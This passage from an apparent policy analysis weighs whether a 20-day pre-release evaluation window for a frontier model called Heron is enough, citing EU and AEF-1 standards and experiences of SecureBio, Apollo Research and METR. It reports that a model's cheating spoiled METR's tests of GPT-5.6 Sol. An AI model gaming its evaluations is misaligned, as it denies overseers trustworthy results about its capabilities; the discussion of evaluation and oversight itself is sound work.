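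Two published standards recommend more time than most evaluators have had, according to miclchen. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks and test methods. Evaluators of substantially new systems often need at least as long, according to AEF-1, a standard for independent assessments. Twenty business days is four weeks, while Heron's 20 calendar days are just under three. Heron's capability and safeguard tests together take five weeks, which would satisfy both standards if all the testing counts.

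So 20 days looks realistic for evaluators who already have working tests and a narrow question. SecureBio examined only biological misuse in its 18 days, and METR left misuse out of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A government review that also covered hacking and deception would need several such groups working at the same time.

Twenty days would often be too short for a question that needs a new experiment. Apollo Research got its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the release. It gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. METR had a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol: the tests existed, but the model's cheating spoiled the results. METR relied instead on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

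That was probably a sensible judgement, but a regulator might not want to rely on the developer's own scores. It could rule in advance that an unclear result on day 20 counts as a failed test. Heron's developer would then have to either wait or apply the stronger safeguards while the evaluators kept working.
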